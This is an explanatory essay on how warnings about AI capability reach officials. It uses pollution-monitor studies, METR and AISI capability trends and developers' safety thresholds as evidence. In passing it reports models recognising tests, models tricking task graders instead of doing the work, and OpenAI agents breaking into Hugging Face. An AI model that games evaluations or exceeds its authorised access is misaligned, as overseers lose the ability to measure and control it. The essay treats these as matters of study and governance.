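A legal duty also gives people a reason to interfere with the measurement. Economists have caught them doing it in two countries.

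Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitors for particle pollution ran only one day in six, on a schedule that the EPA published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou used satellite measurements of haze to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. A six-day cycle falls equally often on each day of the week, so neither traffic nor weather should follow it. Any regular difference therefore suggests that someone was adjusting their behavior to the schedule.

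Zou found that the air was about 1.6% cleaner on monitored days, so even accurate monitor readings understated average pollution. The average difference was small, but the effect was strongest when pollution was high and a city was at risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped arrange the improvement.

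AI tests have the same weakness if the developer knows their date and content in advance, or if the model recognises them, which is the problem Mehta describes. Pollution regulators can solve most of it by measuring every day. Continuous monitoring of an AI model in use would help too, but it would show only the abilities that users happen to call on, and a dangerous one may not appear until somebody tries to draw it out.

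In China, the air-pollution readings were wrong. Local officials ran the monitors, and their superiors judged them partly on the results. The central government then installed automatic stations that sent their data directly to the capital. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), by Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu, compares reported levels of PM10, a measure of coarse and fine particles, just before and just after each of 654 stations became automatic. Automating a station doesn't change the air quality, so a sudden jump in reported levels shows how much pollution the earlier reports had left out.

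Reported PM10 rose by 35% as soon as the equipment changed and stayed higher, so the old figures had shown only about three-quarters of the pollution (1/1.35 ≈ 0.74). The increase was larger in poorer and more polluted cities, which fits concealment better than a difference in how the old and new equipment measured. People also searched online for face masks and air filters more often after the change, which suggests that the false figures had led them to protect themselves too little.

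A developer that writes its own system card is in a somewhat similar position to the Chinese officials, because a high score on a dangerous ability can delay its product. That gives regulators a reason to want some results that don't pass through the company, though it doesn't show that any developer has falsified a result. Automating the tests wouldn't by itself make the results independent, because somebody still has to choose the tasks and decide how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities.

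Even with accurate data, a regulator may do nothing. Mark Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues tested the effect of publicity in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (2024), a field experiment across China. Thousands of China's large industrial polluters have sensors that publish their emissions, so anyone can see when a plant breaks its legal limit. The researchers randomly assigned how volunteers would respond when a plant did so. For some plants, volunteers complained publicly on the social network Weibo and drew the regulator's attention to the post. For others, they complained privately, and for a control group they made no complaint.

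Public complaints cut violations by about 60% and reduced emissions, while private ones had a more modest effect. The researchers also added likes and shares to randomly chosen posts, and regulators put more effort into those cases. Since the underlying violations were comparable, this is strong evidence that officials responded to visibility itself. The researchers also varied the share of plants targeted for complaints from place to place, and found no sign that regulators neglected other plants to handle the complaints.

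The experiment in China is an argument for publishing AI alerts, since the private route worked less well there than the public one. But telling the public that a model can find flaws in banking software may help an attacker before the banks can respond, a risk that doesn't arise with news of a leaking factory. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes telling defenders first for that reason. A possible compromise is to publish the fact that an alert exists and the date by which the recipient must answer, but hold back the technical details.

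### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Methane and air pollution are very different from AI capability, but alerts about them help show how recipients respond to warnings. An official who ignores a methane notice may have the same reasons as one who ignores an AI notice, such as a lack of staff, legal power or public pressure.

A methane plume is a physical quantity that satellites can measure without the operator's permission, although estimates of its size vary between instruments. An AI capability, by contrast, has to be inferred from tests, and the most useful tests before release depend on access that the developer grants. A low score may mean that the model lacks the capability or that the testers didn't find a way to elicit it.

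Unlike the danger from a leaking valve, a model's capability also depends on how people use it. A model that fails at a task in one attempt may succeed when someone gives it software tools, more time or several copies of itself to work with. If someone finds a new way to use the model, a tester's finding from March can be out of date by June even though nobody has altered the model.

Repairs to methane leaks are also easier to check than safeguards on AI models. The Hassi Messaoud plume disappeared from satellite images, although a leak too small for the satellites to detect could have remained. When a developer adds safeguards to a model, the dangerous ability may still be there, and testers can only report that they failed to get past the safeguards. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, the developer can't recall the copies.

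The biggest difference between these alerts and AI warnings is legal. The American cities and Chinese plants in these studies faced numerical pollution limits. The rules on methane are less clear-cut because many of the plumes that UNEP reports come from permitted releases, but an inspector can usually look up what a site's permit allows. A dangerous capability in an AI model usually doesn't violate any rule, even where the law requires the developer to report on the risk. An official who receives a warning about a model may therefore have to work out what the developer should do before asking whether anyone can make it do so.

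## Slow measurement series and the experiments on gradual change

Much of the public evidence about AI capability comes from repeated measurements, each usually a little higher than the last. METR publishes the best-known series, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes one on hacking. Both are gradual signals, in which no single increase requires a decision. The recipient of a methane notice is told about a specific leak and asked to reply, whereas an official who wants to act on one of these series has to decide when.

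### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark as passed or failed. It pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow person affects less than the ordinary kind. If it has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an estimate. The AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR's staff look for runs in which it tricked the marking program instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve to the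 results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and β describes how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a group of similar ones.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, it is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 would have an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so the 80% horizon is more useful to someone who needs reliable work.

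A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Models usually finish much faster, so it isn't the time a model works alone, as people often assume. People also misread it as even odds on every two-hour task, but a model's success rate varies widely among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

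The human times come from people new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day. An employee who knows the project would often be faster. In a January note for METR (2026), one of the measure's main creators wrote that many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

### How fast the horizon has grown

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 of the models. The growth rate depends heavily on the starting year.

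| Models included | Doubling time | Implied growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The 89-day doubling time deserves the most caution because it rests on the shortest period and METR published no confidence interval for it. It also depends on the choice of tasks. With the old collection of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks lowered the scores of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper although the models had not changed.

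METR then found that its software had mistakenly been adding a penalty that made the fitted curves too shallow. The correction on March 3 lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less (METR, 2026). A 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling, so the correction slows the recent trend slightly but doesn't return it to the seven-month pace.

Outside re-analyses support the trend more than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, and would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the error in the human times were as large as the usual difference between two people.

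Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether tasks get harder for AI at the same rate as they get longer for humans, and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had one of about an hour. Part of the rapid growth since 2024 may reflect models passing through this easier range.

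### When the tasks became too easy

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led METR's chart with a time horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR excluded publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes. When METR asked about this, Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks. METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can change the estimate.

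The collection had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. None took over 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original measure had taken people eight hours or less. On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

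METR's chart was therefore least precise when its values were highest. This would matter less if the chart had a threshold for issuing a warning before that point, but it has none, so readers who had waited for a clearer signal got a wider confidence interval.

In November, METR released a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are rising quickly and getting harder to measure. The new tasks also revealed a weakness in the models' judgment. When models had to design new AI tests, METR's researchers scored the tests and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

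Some of the best evidence is now inside the companies. METR spent August 12 to October 29 studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving, with access to internal data, staff and results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but called that figure very uncertain. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR reported that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders could check little of the reasoning behind the warning.

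### Why a sceptical official might wait

An official who doubts METR's chart can cite Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which argues that the chart badly overstates what AI can do in real work, because a computer can only mark tasks with clear answers. Naam's main evidence is data from inside OpenAI and Google.

OpenAI's figures show a lower level of ability than METR's. *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's tasks, the best models had already reached a 50% success rate on much longer work. The difference makes sense because OpenAI's tasks came from its own projects, with the context and unresolved details that METR's tasks leave out.

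But OpenAI's success rate also doubled in seven months, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Naam's criticism is a good reason to distrust claims that AI can replace a researcher for two days at a time, but a much weaker reason to ignore that both series are rising. A government deciding how long it has to prepare needs to consider both the level and the growth rate, and an error in the level changes the timeline less than it seems to. If METR's horizon is four times too long, the error is two doublings, or about eight months if the horizon doubles every four months.

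### The British series on hacking

AISI measures time horizons for cyber tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program and exploiting it. Its measure is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the one in METR's main chart. The task lengths come from timing experts on over a third of the tasks and from expert estimates for the rest.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months, which is growth of about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, or almost 6 times a year. Leaving out any single model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 rose well above both trends. AISI didn't know whether they were exceptions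 or the start of a faster trend.

AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results, using the 80% horizon and models since late 2024. This figure is closer to AISI's own estimate than to METR's 89 days, and is probably safer to quote for recent progress.

AISI ran out of difficult tasks too. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps the series comparable across models, but the published horizons therefore understate what an attacker could get from the same model by letting it process more text.

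### Who acted on the charts

No law or formal regulatory decision appears to cite METR's time horizon or AISI's doubling times as its reason. The series may still have influenced officials who didn't cite them, but nobody can trace a rule to a particular measurement, as one can trace an Ibama fine to a satellite alert.

One explanation is that lawmakers tied their rules to a different quantity. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes how regulation of frontier models relied mainly on how much computing was used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. An American executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used 10^26. Developers had meanwhile found other ways to improve models, such as letting them reason for longer before answering. A model can therefore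 rise on METR's chart without crossing any new legal threshold. The European Commission can also classify a model by its capabilities, but it has to decide to do so.

AISI's series has a better chance of reaching someone with power, because AISI is part of the British government and tracks cyber progress to help governments prepare. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on its own tests of more than 30 systems over two years. AISI made the 4.7-month estimate internally in February and published it in May, so ministers may have had about three months to prepare before the public knew.

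The visible reaction has mostly been statements and advice. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Jade Leung, the prime minister's AI adviser and AISI's chief technology officer, praised the trends report as the most robust public evidence from any government body on the speed of AI progress. Her praise doesn't count as a response, and she helped produce the report. The National Cyber Security Centre, which works with AISI, has published practical advice to businesses on using AI to find weaknesses in their own systems. AISI doesn't claim that its doubling times prompted this advice, and the arrival of Mythos Preview is at least as likely to have done so.

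Companies have gone somewhat further in adopting measurement, at least in what they propose. OpenAI argues that the law should require AI developers to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. According to Zvi's newsletter *AI #197*, OpenAI also published a series showing how well its models predict text before further training, and suggested that the industry could use it to help pace development. Neither proposal commits OpenAI to slow down when a measurement reaches a certain level.

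Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. After METR studied the company, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed it, Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. This was Cotra's own reading of the policy, and it doesn't show what Anthropic decided to do.

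Cotra's forecasts also show how hard it is to act on a steady exponential trend. In January 2026, she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and within weeks the next one reached about 12. By early March, she thought her forecast was much too low. She had made it even though she worked at METR and understood the chart's weaknesses better than almost any official could.

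The same result shocked others. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reports that the mood in the technology industry went from "feverish to panicked" when METR published the score for Opus 4.6. A gradual series can apparently produce a sudden signal when one point lands far above the trend line, but mainly for people already watching it.

### Two scientific reports in 2026

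International panels have tried to make this evidence hard for governments to overlook. The second International AI Safety Report appeared in February 2026, shortly before a summit of governments in India. More than 100 experts contributed, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may adopt rules that don't work if they act early, or may act too late if they wait for firm evidence. It summarises the science but makes no policy recommendations. This helps governments with different views accept it, but it also means that no ministry receives a specific request.

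A United Nations panel of 40 scientists, co-chaired by Bengio, published a preliminary report in July. According to dpa-AFX, the panel expected AI agents to soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks, and it warned that no reliable methods existed for controlling highly autonomous systems. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told governments not to wait.

There is no well-documented case of a government changing a rule because of either report. Both are recent, and a law that begins with a scientific report can take years. In the four-link chain, the reports mainly improve delivery. They reach governments through a channel that governments set up themselves, which should help with trust if Meyer is right about whom officials listen to. But each report covers dozens of risks, so it is more like an annual survey than a warning about a specific danger.

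### Experiments on gradual and sudden signals

Psychologists have studied several reasons why people might fail to respond to a danger that grows slowly. The most famous experiment comes from *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), by Bibb Latané and John Darley. They asked male students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, let smoke in through a wall vent, and watched for up to six minutes to see whether anyone would leave and report it.

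Of the 24 students who were alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke. When a student sat with two actors who had instructions to ignore the smoke, only 1 in 10 reported it. When three real participants sat together, somebody reported the smoke in only 3 of 8 groups. If each member had been as likely to report it as a student alone, at least one would have done so in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

Students who stayed in the room explained the smoke as something harmless, such as steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Each saw that the others looked calm, partly because the others were also looking around to see how people reacted. Latané and Darley varied who was in the room with each student but not the smoke, so the experiment doesn't show that people react less to slow dangers than to sudden ones. It is more relevant to a group of regulators in which nobody wants to be the first to call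 a chart alarming.

Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman tested the effect of the pace of change in *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009). In four laboratory experiments, participants decided whether to approve other people's estimates of the money in jars of coins. The people making the estimates had a reason to overstate them. The estimates rose gradually over many rounds for some participants and jumped for others. Participants were more likely to accept inflated estimates when the increase had been gradual.

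Their role was close to a regulator's, because they checked the claims of someone who stood to gain. The parallel is looser for capability, since rising scores are usually reported honestly, and closer for safety practices. A developer that shortens its testing by a few days with each model might meet less resistance than one that halves its testing time at once.

People also get used to conditions they still dislike. Frances Moore and colleagues, in *Rapidly Declining Remarkability of Temperature Anomalies May Obscure Public Perception of Climate Change* (2019), analysed more than two billion Twitter posts from users in the United States. Unusual temperatures led people to post more about the weather, but the effect faded if the same temperatures kept returning. People seemed to judge what was normal from the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier. The tone of their posts still worsened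 in the unusual weather, which suggests that they continued to dislike it after they stopped mentioning it.

AI is changing much faster than the weather, so people may not get used to it in the same way. METR's horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after Kwa and colleagues published the measure. Someone whose idea of normal came from two to eight years earlier would be astonished by every new model. If people do take AI progress for granted, they must be adjusting much faster than they do to the weather, and we can't tell from Moore's data whether they are.

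The way a series is presented can change how people react to the same trend. Grace Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Binary Climate Data Visuals Amplify Perceived Impact of Climate Change*. Some participants saw a town's winter temperatures rising unevenly over the years, and others saw whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. In the main experiments, with 799 people, those who saw the lake record judged the impact of climate change to be greater by 0.40 standard deviations (95% interval 0.26 to 0.54), a moderate effect. Follow-up experiments suggested that the lake record made a gradual trend look like a sudden shift.

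AISI already publishes both gradual and yes-or-no measures. Its doubling times resemble the temperature curve. It also runs two simulated attacks on small, undefended company networks, each of which a model either completes or doesn't. A later version of Mythos Preview completed one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. "A model has taken over this network for the first time" is probably easier for a minister to grasp than a change in the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7. But a yes-or-no result can make a small improvement look like a large one, and a minister who later discovers this may trust the next result less.

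### How institutions respond to slow change

These studies tested individuals, mostly students and members of the public. Agencies have staff whose job is to read reports, and they can decide in advance what to do when a number reaches a certain level. They also have budgets, rivals and full agendas, which the participants don't. Political scientists have studied agencies and legislatures directly, though without random assignment.

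Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines "focusing events", which are sudden, rare and harmful events, such as oil spills and earthquakes, that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. Congress had tried and failed for more than a decade to pass an oil pollution law when the *Exxon Valdez* tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The spill gave legislators a reason to finish that work, and they passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

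Birkland found that an event changes policy more when an organised group is ready to use it. American earthquakes tended to advance policy because engineers and seismologists had proposals ready. Hurricanes often did more damage, but they had no comparable group behind them and changed policy less. A slow measurement series could therefore be useful even if nobody acts on it at the time, because it gives people a reason to draft proposals before an event makes them popular.

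Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), found that policy tends to change very little for long periods and then change abruptly, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. Legislators can attend to only a few subjects at a time, and groups that benefit from an existing policy defend it. Small signals build up without effect until the subject gets legislators' attention, often because someone has described it in a new way or taken it to a different committee or court. In later work on government budgets, Jones and Baumgartner found the pattern this would produce, with many tiny changes, a few enormous ones and fewer moderate ones than in a normal distribution.

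If AI policy works this way, a smooth rise in capability would lead to long inaction and then a large, possibly clumsy response. The effect of slow warnings would also be very hard to measure. For example, a government might ignore ten AISI reports and then pass a law within weeks of a cyberattack. Researchers comparing policy before and after the attack would attribute the law to the attack, although the law's requirements might have come from the reports.

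### The fire-alarm debate

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the smoke experiment to make a much stronger claim in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that no event would persuade people generally that AI would soon match humans across most kinds of thinking until it was about to do so or already had.

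Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm lets people walk out without looking foolish, because everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it too. It does this even though smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire, since most alarms are false or drills. He thought AI would never provide a comparable signal. However impressive a new system was, respected experts could still point to everything it couldn't do, and anyone who reacted strongly would still risk embarrassment.

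Yudkowsky also doubted that researchers would foresee the final steps. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. At a conference on AI, Yudkowsky asked prominent researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. They struggled to answer, which suggested to him that their confidence about more distant achievements had little basis.

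In *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, questioned whether fire alarms work as Yudkowsky described. People often ignore them or wait for another sign before they move. Societies also deal with many dangers without an alarm, as evidence accumulates, people argue about it, and some begin to act where others can see them. Grace thought fear of looking foolish was a real obstacle, but that people could reduce it in many small ways without waiting for a single event to remove it.

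Grace has the better case about institutions. The students in the smoke-filled room had six minutes and sat with strangers, whereas regulators have years, can commission their own tests and can write a rule for when to act. Ibama needed only coordinates and an instruction to go there, even if not everyone in Brazil agreed that the forest was in danger. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger where no such instruction exists. METR's chart comes with none, and each of its readers can look at the same rising line and wait for someone else to act.

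His claim is also hard to test. If a dramatic AI event prompts some governments to act but not others, a supporter can say it wasn't a true alarm, and if nobody acts, the supporter can count that as confirmation.

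## Developers' own thresholds: tests that are meant to trigger safeguards

The largest AI developers have adopted if-then policies, which contain the kind of instruction that METR's chart lacks. Under such a policy, a company names a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and commits in advance to stronger safeguards, or to a halt, if a model has it. The level of ability that triggers these measures is called a capability threshold.

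A company that sets a threshold in advance decides when safeguards are required before it has a finished product to sell. A fixed threshold also offers some protection against the mistake that Gino and Bazerman's participants made, which was to accept misconduct more readily when it developed gradually. A reviewer who compares each new model only with the last one could easily overlook gradual change in the same way.

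The same company runs the tests, receives the results and decides how to respond, so a warning doesn't have to reach a ministry before someone can act on it. But the company may lose money if it acts.

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic's example.

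In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) urged governments to adopt rules that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain milestones and relax if progress slowed. They saw company commitments as a stopgap until those rules existed, and wanted outsiders to scrutinise the commitments. Because tests can miss a dangerous ability, they also asked for large safety margins.

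The table lists four thresholds that led to new safeguards and the first model that the company treated as reaching each one. ASL-3 stands for AI Safety Level 3, Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards.

| Threshold | Ability that defines it | First model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons (requires ASL-3) | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 |
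| OpenAI, "High" in biology | Gives novices with basic training meaningful help in creating biological or chemical threats | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 |
| OpenAI, "High" in cybersecurity | Develops working remote attacks on well-defended systems through unknown flaws, or meaningfully helps with complex, stealthy intrusions | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" in cybersecurity | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

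### Safeguards before certainty

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards although it had not determined that the model needed them. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic's policy required the safeguards if a model reached the capability threshold, or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. A model whose test score is too high to rule an ability out but too low to confirm it therefore gets the same safeguards as a model that has the ability. Developers call this acting "as a precaution".

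Opus 4's results on weapons were in between. In one controlled trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). With groups this small, one or two unusually skilled people could change the result.

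Expert testers noted substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. They also saw critical errors that would have prevented many people from succeeding, as The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* reports. Anthropic later said it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons.

Anthropic was more confident that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the next set of safeguards. According to its system card, a biosecurity expert spent two days testing whether the model could help other experts design new biological threats, and found it about as capable as a version of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

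The ASL-3 safeguards changed both the product and the company's security. Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI programs that read requests and answers and block a narrow class of weapons-related material, and offered rewards to people who found ways around them. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to make the model harder to steal. One of them limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model, which makes a large model slow to copy and gives the company a better chance of noticing and stopping a theft.

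Anthropic started preparing ASL-3 protections before it needed them. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not require ASL-3, but that the company expected one of its next models might. The tests on Sonnet 3.7 worked as an early warning, giving Anthropic about three months to prepare for the next model.

The company credits its policy with pushing it to build the classifiers. It has an interest in saying so, but the claim is believable. Classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests, so they are an odd thing to build for commercial reasons alone, although fear of a scandal might have led the company to build something similar.

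Anthropic called its ASL-3 measures "precautionary and provisional", as quoted in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025). The company said it might remove them if it found Opus 4 was below the threshold. In 2026, it instead committed to keeping at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. According to its transparency page, Anthropic has since released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same weapons protections as Claude Opus 5.

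### OpenAI's public warning about biology

On June 18, 2025, OpenAI publicly warned in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected its upcoming models to reach the High level. It promised not to release such a model until it was confident it had sufficiently reduced the risks. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quotes an OpenAI official who thought the safeguards would need "near perfection". The warning did not require anyone outside the company to act, though OpenAI invited government researchers and non-profit groups to a July meeting on biodefence.

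On July 17, 29 days after the warning, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out long tasks, and treated it as High. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent scored higher than earlier models on questions about faulty laboratory procedures, but below the median score of 19 PhD scientists. On a virology test, it did no better than earlier models.

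SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, asked the agent ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while the older model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with the agent and found its knowledge close to their own. But it made errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It acted because its earlier models had already been close to the High threshold. Each recent gain looked minor, but OpenAI thought that several together could push a model past it. This is a rare documented case of an institution acting on a gradual signal instead of waiting for a sudden jump.

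The new safeguards included refusals of requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and a system that sent suspicious requests to experts for review, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). OpenAI later treated its GPT-5 reasoning model as High on the same grounds, according to the *GPT-5* system card.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for acting without definitive evidence. *ChatGPT Agent*, on the website AI Safety Claims Analysis, criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it had put its High-level security controls in place. It added that the standard for those controls was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

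### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI prepared for the High level in cybersecurity in much the same way. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, it said it was planning as though each new model could reach that level, so it didn't have to change its plans suddenly when it first treated a model as High in February 2026. It had to deal with the level above High six months later.

In early August, tests of an unreleased model called Astra showed large gains in hacking ability. On August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and published this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. It also promised to have government agencies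 and safety organisations test the model.

A model that can break into well-defended systems might do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, before any safeguards that start at release. OpenAI's framework therefore requires stronger safeguards during development as well.

That month, OpenAI was also dealing with a July incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for urgency. OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks after the break-in. The pause in Astra work that did not meet the new rules came after the test results, so it is much clearer evidence of a response to a capability alert.

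On September 1, 25 days after the first notice, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT‑5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

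Experts also tested Astra against a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. In the browser attack, opening a single file let Astra's code run commands on the computer.

These results are more conclusive than the ones in biology. A working attack on a browser demonstrates the dangerous ability, whereas a high score in virology is only a reason to suspect that a novice could make a weapon, and nobody can ethically test that with a real pathogen. This helps explain why OpenAI could replace "cannot rule out" with a firm finding in less than a month.

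OpenAI announced in the same document that Astra had crossed the threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The rollout began on September 3 with a limited set of customers. Only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first, and a programme called Daybreak Blue would later extend access to more people who defend computer systems.

When OpenAI tested whether its models could be tricked into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. About one in twelve attempts still got past Astra's own refusals, although OpenAI runs separate filters behind them. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate customers' harmless work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

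OpenAI might have restricted Astra even without a written threshold. Anthropic had already limited the release of its Mythos Preview model earlier in the year, and an unrestricted launch would have been hard to defend after the Hugging Face break-in. The framework probably influenced when OpenAI disclosed the finding more than whether it restricted the model. It gave OpenAI a reason to publish an uncertain finding within a day, weeks before it had a product to announce.

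### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

Besides safeguards, Anthropic originally promised to pause training if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its statement that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. Anthropic dropped the commitment on February 24, 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy.

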